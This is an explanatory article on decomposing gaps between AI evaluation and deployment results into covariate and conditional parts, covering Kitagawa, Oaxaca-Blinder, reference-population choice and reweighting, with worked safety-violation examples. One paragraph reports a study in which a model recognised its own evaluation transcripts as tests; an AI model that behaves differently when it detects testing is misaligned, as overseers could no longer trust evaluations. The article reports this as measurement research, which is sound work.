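# Decomposing performance and behavior gaps between evaluation and deployment populations

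## What does it mean to split a gap between evaluation and deployment?

Developers test an AI model before they release it, and people then use it on different inputs and under different conditions. The average result usually differs too. A model that answered 95% of test questions correctly may do much worse in use, and a chatbot that broke its content rules in 3% of test conversations may break them in 1% or 6% of real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" of this sort and concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior.

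Decomposition splits such a gap into two parts, using arithmetic that at its simplest requires only averages. One part arises because the model receives a different mix of inputs in deployment, and the other because outcomes differ on the same kind of input. Demographers and economists split differences in death rates and wages this way decades before machine-learning researchers adopted the idea.

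### Two populations and an outcome

The *evaluation population* is the collection of inputs and conditions on which people test the model, before or outside real use. The *deployment population* is the collection of inputs and conditions in real use. Each case in either population has recorded features, such as the topic of a request, its length, the type of user, or a patient's age. Statisticians call these features *covariates* and write them as X. Each case also has an *outcome*, Y, which is the quantity to be averaged. The *gap* is the average of Y in deployment minus the average of Y in evaluation. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap in the same direction.

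The same arithmetic applies to any Y, but how Y is measured depends on what it is. In a *performance gap*, Y is whether the model made an error, which we determine by comparing its answer with a label (an answer known to be right). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland, so its error rates were 30% and 39%, a gap of +9 percentage points.

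In a *behavior gap*, Y is 1 if the response shows some behavior and 0 if it does not, so the average of Y is how often the behavior occurs. There is no correct answer to compare with, so a person or another model has to read the response and decide. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. They used an AI grader, with the same grading procedure for simulated and real conversations. This matters because a grader that became stricter between the two measurements would create a gap even if the model had not changed.

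The two populations can differ in two ways. *Covariate shift* is a difference in how often each value of X occurs. *Conditional shift* is a difference in the outcome among cases with the same X. Some covariate shift is almost guaranteed in safety testing because most real users are not trying to make the model fail, while developers deliberately choose difficult, severe or adversarial test prompts, as Williams and colleagues point out.

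### A worked example

Suppose a developer classifies each request as high-risk or ordinary, so that X has two values, and lets Y be whether the response violates the developer's content policy. A difference in the violation rate between evaluation and deployment is then a behavior gap. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

| Kind of request | Share in evaluation | Violation rate in evaluation | Share in deployment | Violation rate in deployment |
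|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 60% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| All requests | 100% | 3.4% | 100% | 2.6% |

The bottom row is easiest to check by counting. Of 1,000 evaluation requests, 600 are high-risk and produce 30 violations, and 400 are ordinary and produce 4. The total is 34 violations, or 3.4% of requests. Of 1,000 deployment requests, 100 are high-risk and produce 8 violations, and 900 are ordinary and produce 18. The total is 26, or 2.6%.

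The overall violation rate fell by 0.8 points after release, even though the model does worse in deployment on both high-risk and ordinary requests. The rate fell because deployment contains far fewer high-risk requests, which are the most likely to lead to a violation. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the model's behavior had improved.

To put numbers on this, the developer applies the evaluation violation rates to the deployment mix. In 1,000 requests, 100 high-risk ones at 5% and 900 ordinary ones at 1% would produce 5 + 9 = 14 violations, or 1.4%. This hypothetical average is the *counterfactual mean*, the average outcome if one population's distribution of X were combined with the other population's outcomes given X. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the same quantity with two hospitals.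 An analyst at the hospital with the higher death rate asks how that rate would change if its patients had the risk factors of the other hospital's patients, but the outcome for each type of patient stayed the same.

With the counterfactual mean in the middle, the developer can walk from one total to the other in two steps:

- from 3.4% to 1.4%, by changing only the mix of requests: covariate shift contributes −2.0 points;
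- from 1.4% to 2.6%, by changing only the violation rates: conditional shift contributes +1.2 points.

The two contributions add up to the gap of −0.8. A safety team would want to see the +1.2, which the totals don't show. It amounts to 12 extra violations per 1,000 requests. Only 3 of these come from high-risk requests. The other 9 come from ordinary requests, because these make up nine-tenths of the traffic and their violation rate doubled.

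Here the evaluation population is the *reference population*, meaning that its outcome rates given X stay fixed while the mix of X changes. Changing the rates first and the mix second would give different contributions.

Reversals like this one, where every subgroup moves one way and the total moves the other, are called Simpson's paradox, and they occur in real data. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compared deaths among confirmed cases in China, reported on 17 February 2020, with those in Italy, reported on 9 March. Italy's fatality rate was lower in every age group in which anyone had died, but its overall rate was higher, at 4.4% against China's 2.3%. Roughly 40% of the Italian cases were people aged 70 or over, compared with 12% of the Chinese ones. Applying the Italian age mix to China's age-specific fatality rates raises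 the overall rate by 3.3 points, to about 5.6%. The actual difference between the countries was 2.2 points before rounding, which leaves −1.1 points for conditional shift.

Later data from Italy show why it is useful to keep the parts separate. Over the following eleven weeks, the difference between the two countries' overall rates grew from 2.2 to 11.4 points, while the part due to the age mix stayed between 3 and 3.5 points. Nearly all the growth was therefore in the conditional part, meaning that the death rate among Italian patients of a given age had risen while the Chinese figures were held fixed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that this change coincided with reports that the health system in northern Italy was near collapse, though they call any explanation speculative. They also warn that confirmed cases depend on whom a country tests. Similar caution applies to any conditional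 part, because it contains everything that the recorded covariates do not capture, including measurement problems.

### The general identity

For any set of covariates, write $p_E(x)$ for the share of evaluation cases with X = x and $m_E(x)$ for the average outcome among them, and write $p_D(x)$ and $m_D(x)$ for the same two things in deployment. An overall average is then a sum over the values of X, each value's average outcome times its share. The gap splits as follows:

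$$
\begin{aligned}
\underbrace{\sum_x p_D(x)\,m_D(x) - \sum_x p_E(x)\,m_E(x)}_{\text{gap}}
&= \underbrace{\sum_x p_D(x)\,m_E(x) - \sum_x p_E(x)\,m_E(x)}_{\text{covariate shift}} \\
&\quad + \underbrace{\sum_x p_D(x)\,m_D(x) - \sum_x p_D(x)\,m_E(x)}_{\text{conditional shift}}
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a telescoping sum. The counterfactual mean, $\sum_x p_D(x)\,m_E(x)$, appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and leaves the gap. The two parts add up to the gap without any empirical assumptions, but they are defined only if the evaluation contains some cases of every kind that occurs in deployment, since $m_E(x)$ has no value for a kind the evaluation lacks.

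The covariate term is how much the average would have changed if deployment had changed only which cases arrive. It equals $\sum_x (p_D(x) - p_E(x))\,m_E(x)$, so a new mix of cases matters only if outcomes vary with X. If the model had violated the policy on 3% of high-risk requests and 3% of ordinary requests in testing, changing only their proportions would have left the overall rate at 3%. The term uses no outcomes from deployment, so a developer who can estimate the coming mix of requests can calculate it before release.

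The conditional term, $\sum_x p_D(x)\,(m_D(x) - m_E(x))$, measures how much outcomes differ between deployment and evaluation on the same kind of case, weighting each kind by how often it occurs in deployment. Estimating this term does require outcomes from real use, or from a good imitation of it.

The same identity appears under several sets of names. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss (a numerical penalty for a wrong prediction) as Y and calls the two parts covariate shift and outcome shift. Econometricians, as Quintero and colleagues recount, call them the *explained* and *unexplained* components, because the recorded covariates account for only the first. In machine learning, "covariate shift" commonly has a narrower meaning, which is that the inputs change *and* the outcomes given the inputs stay the same. *A Domain-Region Based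 Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (2023) defines it this way. When the term names one part of a gap, it does not imply that the outcomes given the inputs stay the same, and the worked example contains both kinds of shift.

How a gap divides into covariate and conditional parts depends on what X records. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They also randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to use either one of those models or whatever help they would normally use. People working with the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. If X records only which of the ten scenarios a case belongs to, the split is correct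 but not very informative, because the mix of scenarios is about the same on both sides. The covariate part is then roughly zero, and the whole drop of about 60 points is conditional.

Raman and colleagues split the same drop into smaller steps. Replacing the doctors' wording with single queries written by patients took performance from 95% to 83%, moving to conversations of several turns took it to 64%, and having real users make the final decision took it to 34%. This is again a telescoping sum, now with two intermediate averages, and the contributions are −12, −19 and −30 points. The size of each depends on the order of the steps, and the researchers offer the split only as a rough ranking of what to test first, which seems appropriate. Some of the 30 points in the last step reflect a change in what the researchers were scoring. The two-part identity assumes that Y means the same thing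 in both populations, but in the benchmark Y is whether the *model* named the right condition, and in the trial it is whether the *person* wrote one down.

### What each part calls for

Developers and evaluators split the gap because its two parts have different remedies. Singh and colleagues imagine an algorithm for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. Accuracy may have dropped seriously for one group of patients, even though nobody would act on an overall drop of two points. The right fix depends on the cause, for instance whether the second hospital's staff record certain diseases differently or prescribe different drugs.

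When covariate shift dominates, the test results may be accurate for each kind of input but mixed in the wrong proportions. The easy remedy is *reweighting*, which means counting each test result as heavily as its kind of input occurs in deployment. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives an estimator for such "deployment-weighted scores", assuming that outcomes within each category stay the same after release. In the worked example, the reweighted score is the counterfactual mean, 1.4%, which is 1.2 points below the real 2.6%. Given the right mix, a reweighted test score always misses by exactly the conditional part of the gap. Where the test holds few or no inputs of some kind that users send, there are too few results to reweight, and the evaluator has to write or collect new inputs.

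A large conditional part requires finding out what differed between inputs in the same category, because reweighting the categories can't change what happened within them. For the employment model, Cai and colleagues suggest collecting and labeling enough data in Maryland to train a new model, or looking for extra covariates that would make the two states comparable again. The second suggestion also applies to the worked example, where "high-risk" may be too coarse a label, and the high-risk requests that real users send may be nastier than the ones in the test.

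The conditions around the input may also contribute to the gap. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 points between test formats, even when the questions come from the same pool. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled 98.9–100% of those from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. These figures measure how easily the model can tell a test from real use when asked, not how often it does so unprompted or whether its answers change when it does.

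## How does the Oaxaca-Blinder method split a difference in averages, and does the reference population matter?

The worked example split the violation rates using a table with two rows. The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a general method for such tables in 1955. In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately developed a version that uses regressions and can therefore handle many covariates at once. In both versions, the analyst must choose a reference population, and the choice can change the size of each part and sometimes its sign.

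### Job changes and wages

Demographers before Kitagawa *standardized* rates. To compare death rates in two places, for example, they applied each place's age-specific rates to a common age distribution and looked at the difference that remained. Kitagawa showed how to divide the original difference into two parts that add up to it, one for the mix of people and one for the rates within each category. In *Rate decomposition for aggregate data using Das Gupta's method*, Li (2017) reports that Kitagawa first applied her method to the rates at which people changed jobs in two cities, classifying people by whether they had migrated and how long they had been in the labor force.

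Oaxaca and Blinder wanted to know how much of a pay gap reflects discrimination. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, divided the difference between men's and women's wages in the United States into a part due to their characteristics and a part due to how the labor market rewarded those characteristics. He interpreted the second part as discrimination. Blinder (1973), in *Wage Discrimination*, compared white men with black men and with white women. He estimated two kinds of wage equation, which had very different implications. By combining them, he attributed 70% of the race gap and 100% of the sex gap to discrimination. Interpreting the part of a gap that characteristics don't explain as discrimination requires assumptions beyond the decomposition itself.

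Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) report in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that neither Oaxaca nor Blinder knew of Kitagawa's paper when he wrote his own. By September 2024, the two 1973 papers each had more than 10,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Kitagawa's had about 1,200. Some recent authors name the method after all three.

### The linear decomposition

A table stops working when there are many covariates. Ten yes-or-no features already define 1,024 kinds of request, and most of those cells will hold few cases or none. The Oaxaca-Blinder method replaces the table with a linear regression for each population. If g stands for either evaluation (E) or deployment (D), the predicted outcome for a case with covariates x is

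$$
\hat m_g(x) = \alpha_g + x^\top \beta_g .
$$

The intercept $\alpha_g$ is the prediction when every covariate is zero. The list $\beta_g$ has one coefficient, or slope, per covariate, and each coefficient is the change in the prediction when its covariate rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

Analysts usually fit the line by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimize the total squared error. A least-squares line with an intercept always passes through the averages of the data. So if $\mu_g$ is the list of average covariates in population g, the average outcome there is exactly $\bar Y_g = \alpha_g + \mu_g^\top \beta_g$.

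The counterfactual mean, with deployment's covariates and evaluation's outcomes given those covariates, is $\alpha_E + \mu_D^\top \beta_E$. Adding it to the gap and subtracting it again gives

$$
\bar Y_D - \bar Y_E
= \underbrace{(\mu_D - \mu_E)^\top \beta_E}_{\text{covariate shift}}
+ \underbrace{(\alpha_D - \alpha_E) + \mu_D^\top(\beta_D - \beta_E)}_{\text{conditional shift}} .
$$

The covariate part is the sum of the differences in average covariates, each multiplied by its evaluation slope. Analysts often interpret each product as the contribution of a single covariate, which has its own problems. The conditional part is the vertical distance between the two fitted lines at the deployment population's average covariates.

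Quintero and colleagues constructed a simulated medical example. Group H lives in an area with good access to care and has an average body mass index (BMI) of 25. Its average systolic blood pressure is 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI, which comes to 135.4. Group K has worse access to care, an average BMI of 27, and an average blood pressure of 100 + 1.4 × BMI, which comes to 137.8. The gap in average blood pressure, H minus K, is −2.4.

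With K as the reference, people with K's blood pressure at each BMI but H's average BMI would average 100 + 1.4 × 25 = 135.0. Covariate shift is therefore 135.0 − 137.8 = −2.8, and conditional shift is 135.4 − 135.0 = +0.4. Group H's lower average BMI accounts for more than the whole gap, and at equal BMI group H has slightly higher blood pressure.

The blood-pressure example was constructed to be linear, but real relationships often are not. If the true relationship curves, a line that fits the evaluation cases well may predict poorly for inputs that are common in deployment, and the error ends up in the conditional part. An analyst can reduce this risk by fitting a more flexible model to the evaluation cases, running it on the deployment covariates and averaging its predictions. This average also estimates the counterfactual mean, and the two subtractions stay the same.

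### How the regression reduces to Kitagawa's table

Now let the covariates be two indicators, one equal to 1 for high-risk requests and 0 otherwise, the other equal to 1 for ordinary requests and 0 otherwise. The regression needs no intercept, because the two indicators always add up to 1. The average of an indicator is the share of requests of that kind, and least squares sets its coefficient to the average outcome for that kind. The evaluation regression in the worked example therefore has coefficients of 5% and 1%. Its covariate part is

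$$
(0.10 - 0.60)\times 5 + (0.90 - 0.40)\times 1 = -2.5 + 0.5 = -2.0 \text{ points},
$$

the same figure as before.

Oaxaca and Sierminska proved the general equivalence, apparently the first to do so explicitly, 70 years after Kitagawa's paper. The two methods coincide when the outcome is yes-or-no, every covariate consists of categories, and the analyst fits the regressions by ordinary least squares. Kitagawa's method is thus a special case of Oaxaca-Blinder. (If there are several categorical covariates, matching the full table takes an indicator for every combination of categories.)

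In this special case the analyst needs only the shares and the rates, not individual records. Oaxaca and Sierminska mention that this can protect confidentiality. A developer could likewise let outsiders check a split without sharing any conversations.

The regression form can also mislead. In ordinary regression, adding a covariate never lowers the share of variance the model explains. The 2023 working-paper version, *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, quotes Kitagawa's warning that a difference between two rates does not behave this way. Adding a covariate can make the conditional, or unexplained, part larger in size. In the first worked example, the conditional part with no covariates is the whole gap, −0.8 points, and adding the kind of request as a covariate changes it to +1.2 points.

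### The other order, and the interaction

The developer in the worked example changed the mix of requests first and the violation rates second. Suppose the rates change first. Applying the deployment rates to the evaluation mix gives, for every 1,000 requests, 600 at 8% and 400 at 2%. That makes 48 + 8 = 56 violations, so the counterfactual mean is now 5.6%. The steps become:

- from 3.4% to 5.6%, by changing only the violation rates: conditional shift contributes +2.2 points;
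- from 5.6% to 2.6%, by changing only the mix: covariate shift contributes −3.0 points.

Deployment is now the reference population. The gap is still −0.8, but each part has grown by a full point in size.

Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that shows where this point comes from. It measures both changes from the same starting place, the evaluation population, and puts what is left into an *interaction* term:

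$$
\text{gap} = \underbrace{\sum_x (p_D - p_E)\,m_E}_{-2.0}
+ \underbrace{\sum_x p_E\,(m_D - m_E)}_{+2.2}
+ \underbrace{\sum_x (p_D - p_E)(m_D - m_E)}_{-1.0}
$$

where the shares p and average outcomes m all depend on x. In the linear version the interaction is $(\mu_D - \mu_E)^\top(\beta_D - \beta_E)$.

The interaction is negative here because the violation rate rose most on the requests that became rarer. The rate on high-risk requests rose by 3 points while their share fell by 50 points, and the rate on ordinary requests rose by 1 point while their share rose by 50 points. The interaction is therefore −0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.0 points. If both rates had risen by the same amount, the interaction would be zero and the order would make no difference.

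A two-part split must assign the −1.0 to one part or divide it between them. With evaluation as the reference, it goes into the conditional part, which changes from +2.2 to +1.2. With deployment as the reference, it goes into the covariate part, which changes from −2.0 to −3.0. Kitagawa's own two-part version adds half to each, giving −2.5 for the covariate part and +1.7 for the conditional part.

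Sometimes the interaction is so small that the choice of reference population hardly matters. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured how many of the tasks in each posting generative AI could speed up, using a sample of 9.4 million American job postings. They then used the three-part version to examine why the average had fallen. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, 39.5% from changes in the tasks listed within the same kind of job, and 8.5% from the interaction. The mix of jobs accounts for 52% or about 61% of the decline, depending on where the interaction goes, and is the larger part either way.

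An older example in Li's paper gives a different result. Of women with one child, 72.1% wanted more children, compared with 11.5% of women with four or more, a difference of 60.6 points. The women with one child were much younger. Li applies a method by the demographer Prithwis Das Gupta, which divides the interaction symmetrically and extends to any number of factors. It attributes 23.1 points to age and 37.5 to different wishes at the same age.

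In the same table, the contribution of age depends heavily on the reference group, which the symmetric answer does not show. Age accounts for 13.7 points, less than a quarter of the gap, when mothers of four or more are the reference, and 32.5 points, more than half, when mothers of one child are. The results differ because age makes much more difference among mothers of one child. The share of them wanting more children falls from 90% at ages 20–24 to 10% at 40–44, compared with a fall from 37% to 6% among mothers of four or more.

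### When the reference reverses the sign

Economists call this dependence on the reference the *index number problem*, or the *index problem* in Giesecke and Jann's lecture slides, *Decomposition methods*. Oaxaca knew of it in 1973. A difference in the size of a factor's contribution may be tolerable if the factor widens the gap under both references or narrows it under both. Quintero and colleagues tested whether the direction stays the same.

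They used data from 3,429 intensive-care patients. The outcome was death in the hospital, the two populations were men and women, and the covariates were age, type of unit and four measurements at admission, such as heart rate and temperature. They formed 139 subsets, including quartiles of each measurement, tenths of the age range, and 100 random subsamples. For each subset, they computed the split with each population as the reference, using five kinds of model. The most elaborate was TabPFN, a neural network with 25 million parameters, pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Another was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

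The counts below are of subsets in which a part was positive with one reference and negative with the other.

| Model | Explained part reversed | Unexplained part reversed | Either reversed | Either reversed, significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 11 | 17 | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 9 | 21 | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 42 | 49 | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost | 33 | 47 | 62 | 10 |
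| TabPFN | 33 | 56 | 76 | 19 |

With TabPFN, more than half of the subsets had a reversal, and 19 of 139 (13.7%) had a significant one.

These counts are easy to overinterpret. A reversal counted as significant if at least one of the two estimates differed significantly from zero, so the other could be slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. Even by this standard, none of TabPFN's 56 reversals in the unexplained part was significant, which suggests that most were small estimates on either side of zero. The subsets also overlap heavily because they all come from the same patients, so the 139 results are far from independent.

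More flexible models did not always produce more reversals either. Quintero and colleagues also studied the incomes of about 872,000 full-time American workers, comparing groups such as men and women within a state or an industry. Linear regression produced reversals in 35 of 217 comparisons, 11 of them significant at 5%. A flexible tree-based model produced 29, which the researchers did not test for significance.

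The researchers examined one subset of the hospital data closely: 816 patients whose heart rate at admission was elevated but not extreme. Men in this subset died more often than women, by 3.5 percentage points, although with a standard error of 2.3 points the gap itself was uncertain. Linear regression gave these splits, as proportions with standard errors in parentheses:

| Reference | Explained | Unexplained | Gap (men minus women) |
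|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.021 (0.007) | +0.014 (0.025) | +0.035 |
| Men | −0.007 (0.011) | +0.042 (0.025) | +0.035 |

An analyst who used women as the reference would conclude that the men arrived in worse condition, and might look for causes of the extra deaths that arose before admission. If the analyst used men as the reference instead, the men's condition would appear no worse, or even slightly better, and the analyst would look elsewhere for the cause.

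Most of the disagreement comes from age and temperature. The men were on average 3.9 years older. In the women's regression, each year of age raised the predicted risk of death by about 0.4 percentage points, so the age difference accounts for roughly 0.015 of the 0.021. In the men's regression, age had almost no effect, and higher temperature was associated with lower risk. The men also had higher temperatures on average. It is hard to believe that age makes no difference to male intensive-care patients, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in a modest sample.

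The other models only partly support that suspicion. Logistic regression also showed the reversal in the explained part, while the neural network showed one in the unexplained part instead. XGBoost and TabPFN gave positive values for both parts with either reference. But XGBoost's explained part was still 0.004 with women as the reference and 0.029 with men, so the analyst would still have to choose a reference even with a better model.

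### Why more data does not remove the problem

Quintero and colleagues chose the true lines in the blood-pressure example, so it has no noise and no wrong model. Taking K as the reference gave −2.8 for covariate shift and +0.4 for conditional shift. With H as the reference, the counterfactual is H's line at K's average BMI, 110.4 + 1.0 × 27 = 137.4. Covariate shift becomes 135.4 − 137.4 = −2.0, and conditional shift changes sign, becoming 137.4 − 137.8 = −0.4.

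The two lines cross at a BMI of 26. Below that point, group H has higher blood pressure than group K at the same BMI, and above it group H has lower. The method compares the lines at H's average BMI of 25 when K is the reference and at 27 when H is the reference, so the two differences have opposite signs. Both are correct, but neither number alone shows that the direction of the difference depends on BMI.

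For any two populations, let $\delta(x) = m_D(x) - m_E(x)$ be the conditional difference among cases with covariates $x$. The conditional part is the average of $\delta$ over deployment cases if evaluation is the reference, and over evaluation cases if deployment is the reference. Switching the reference can therefore change its sign only if $\delta$ is positive for some inputs and negative for others. In the earlier example, $\delta$ is +3 for high-risk requests and +1 for ordinary ones, so the conditional part is positive for any mix of the two.

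The covariate part reverses sign only if the change of mix lowers the average given one population's outcomes and raises it given the other's. In the worked example, this would happen if ordinary requests led to more violations than high-risk ones in deployment but to fewer in evaluation. With linear regressions, the condition is that $(\mu_D - \mu_E)^\top\beta_E$ and $(\mu_D - \mu_E)^\top\beta_D$ have opposite signs. Neither condition depends on sample size, so unlimited data would only let the analyst measure the reversal more precisely.

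The explained parts under the two references can also differ by any amount. Quintero and colleagues constructed a case with a gap of exactly 1 in which the explained part is 51 with one reference and −49 with the other. A small difference in slopes is enough to produce this when the difference in the covariate is very large.

Quintero and colleagues calculated the fraction of all possible linear coefficients for which switching the reference population reverses a part's sign. They rescaled the covariates and let every coefficient range evenly over an interval centered on zero. For the explained part, the fraction is exactly one half, because the two references agree on the sign half the time if slopes are equally likely to be positive or negative. For the unexplained part, it approaches one half as the number of covariates grows.

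This shows that reversals do not require unusual coefficients, but it is a poor guide to how often they occur, as the researchers acknowledge, because real slopes do not vary at random. A factor that raises the risk for male patients rarely lowers it for female patients, and linear regression reversed the explained part in only 11 of the 139 hospital subsets (8%). Developers might expect something similar for safety tests, where a severe request will usually be riskier than a mild one in both populations. They have less reason to expect such consistency in δ, since a model may do better than its test results on some topics and worse on others.

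### Pooling and averaging

One common response is to take neither population as the reference and hold outcomes at some mixture of the two. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the main proposals all have the form

$$
m_w(x) = w(x)\,m_D(x) + \bigl(1 - w(x)\bigr)\,m_E(x),
$$

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on x. Setting w = 0 gives evaluation as the reference, and w = 1 gives deployment. Among labor economists, Reimers proposed one half and Cotton proposed each group's share of the combined sample. Neumark proposed fitting a single regression to the combined sample without recording who belongs to which group, so that w(x) is the share of cases with covariates x that come from deployment.

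The proposals lead to quite different results in the worked example. The samples have 1,000 requests from each population, except in the row that lists a different size.

| Outcomes held fixed at | Covariate shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation rates | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| Deployment rates | −3.0 | +2.2 |
| Simple average of the two | −2.5 | +1.7 |
| Average weighted by sample size (9,000 deployment, 1,000 evaluation) | −2.9 | +2.1 |
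| Combined sample, populations not recorded | −1.9 | +1.1 |
| Combined sample, with an indicator for the population | −2.3 | +1.5 |

Weighting by sample size makes the result depend on how many requests the developer happened to collect from each population. With 1,000 deployment requests and 9,000 evaluation requests, the value in the last column would be +1.3 instead of +2.1, even though the model and users are the same.

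Neumark's combined regression gives a conditional part of +1.1, which is smaller than with either population as the reference. In the combined sample, most high-risk requests come from evaluation and most ordinary requests come from deployment. The regression has no variable for population, so it attributes part of the difference between the populations to the kind of request. Flachaire and Picard prove that this reference always gives a smaller conditional part than the other standard ones if the conditional difference is the same for every x, though not necessarily otherwise. It has advantages when the two populations barely overlap. However, it tends to understate how much worse the model does on like-for-like requests, which is the wrong direction of error for a safety team.

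An analyst can prevent this absorption by adding a population indicator to the combined regression. *Reference parameters in Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Inequality*, identifies two problems with that remedy. The reference intercept is arbitrary, and the reference slopes are averages of the two populations' slopes, with weights that depend only on how much the covariates vary within each population. In the worked example, the evaluation slope gets 73% of the weight only because a 60/40 mix varies more than a 10/90 mix, which is little reason to trust that slope more.

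Quintero and colleagues object to any pooling because it replaces a choice between two references with a choice among many. Labor economists can sometimes defend a particular mixture by arguing that it represents the wages that would prevail without discrimination. Flachaire and Picard agree that the choice must rest on such an economic assumption. But this assumption has no obvious counterpart for a language model, because its violation rates in testing and in use both describe how it actually behaved, under different conditions.

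Averaging the two orders treats both populations alike, so the analyst doesn't have to pick a weight. Shapley values, a rule from game theory that divides a total among contributors by averaging over every order in which they could join, give the same result. The average is a reasonable short summary when both references agree on the sign, but when they disagree it hides the disagreement, which the analyst needs to see. In the blood-pressure example, the conditional parts of +0.4 and −0.4 average to zero, the same result as for two groups with identical blood pressure at every BMI. In the extreme example, +51 and −49 average to 1, which makes it look as if covariate shift explains the gap perfectly.

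Quintero and colleagues therefore advise analysts to always report the split with both references. This takes little extra work because both splits use the same two fitted models. In their hospital example, they see no reason to consider either reference more natural.

The two references are less interchangeable in pre-release testing, because a developer can compute the covariate part in advance only with evaluation as the reference. Using deployment as the reference is still useful after release, because the conditional part, +2.2 points, then measures how far the test understated violations on its own mix of requests. A developer therefore has reason to report the evaluation-reference split first, but not to omit the other.

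Raman and colleagues suggest a similar rule for splits with more than two steps, where the number of possible orders grows quickly. They treat an assumption behind a benchmark as robustly important if its contribution is large in several orders. But if the sign of the conditional part depends on the order, the developer can't truthfully say that the model got better or worse overall on comparable inputs, and has to find out which inputs it does better on and which it does worse on.

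## How does reweighting extend the split to whole distributions?

The Oaxaca-Blinder method splits a difference in averages, but two populations can have the same average while their worst cases differ greatly. Suppose a grader scores every response for harm, from 0 (none) to 10 (catastrophic). In evaluation, 100 of 1,000 responses score 1, and in deployment, 10 of 1,000 score 10. All other responses score 0. The average is 0.1 in both populations, so the difference in averages is zero, even though only deployment produced catastrophic responses.

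A safety team would learn more from the share of responses above some score, or from a high *quantile* such as the 90th percentile, than from the mean. The 90th percentile is the lowest score with at least 90% of responses at or below it. To split a gap in either statistic, the analyst needs the whole counterfactual distribution, not just its mean.

Labor economists also needed to split whole distributions, because average wages don't measure inequality. In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) studied where in the American wage distribution weaker unions and a lower minimum wage had made a difference. They gave workers from one year unequal weights, so that their characteristics matched those of workers from another year, instead of modeling wages.

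### How to compute the weights

To give evaluation cases the deployment mix, each case needs the weight $w(x) = p_D(x)/p_E(x)$, the share of its kind in deployment divided by the share in evaluation. With many covariates, nobody can count these shares cell by cell. Bayes' rule turns the problem into one of classification:

$$
w(x) = \frac{P(D \mid x)}{P(E \mid x)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(D)} .
$$

Here $P(D \mid x)$ is the probability that a case with covariates x, drawn from the two samples combined, comes from deployment, and $P(D)$ is the share of all cases that do. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

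1. Combine the two samples and label each case with its population.
2. Fit a model that predicts the label from X. DiNardo and colleagues used a probit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. In machine learning, such a model is a *domain classifier*.
3. Convert the predicted probability for each evaluation case into a weight.
4. Recompute the statistic of interest, or the whole distribution, on the weighted evaluation cases, and compare it with both actual ones.

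In the earlier example, 1,000 requests from each population include 700 high-risk ones, of which 100 come from deployment. The odds that a high-risk request comes from deployment are therefore 100 to 600, and its weight is 1/6. For ordinary requests the odds are 900 to 400, so the weight is 2.25. The 30 high-risk violations in evaluation now count as 5 and the 4 ordinary ones as 9, which gives the familiar 14 per 1,000, or 1.4%. (The second fraction in the formula corrects for unequal samples. With 9,000 deployment requests the high-risk odds would be 900 to 600, and multiplying by 1,000/9,000 gives 1/6 again.)

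The same weights work for any statistic because they are computed without outcomes. For example, ten evaluation responses might have harm scores of 9, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1 for high-risk requests and 4, 2, 1 and 0 for ordinary ones. The unweighted 90th percentile is 7. After reweighting, the three responses that score 5 or more carry only 0.5 of the total weight of 10, so the 90th percentile falls to 4. If the 90th percentile in deployment is 6, the gap of −1 consists of −3 from covariate shift and +2 from conditional shift.

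Any other statistic splits the same way, with its value in the reweighted sample replacing the counterfactual mean. The analyst could also reweight deployment cases to the evaluation mix, and the choice of reference matters as it does for averages. Reweighting evaluation cases to the deployment mix produces very large weights for kinds of cases that are rare in evaluation but common in deployment.

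### Unions, the minimum wage and American pay

DiNardo and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, which recorded hourly wages for about 150,000 workers a year from 1979 on. They focused on 1979 to 1988, when inequality rose sharply, and held one factor after another at its 1979 level.

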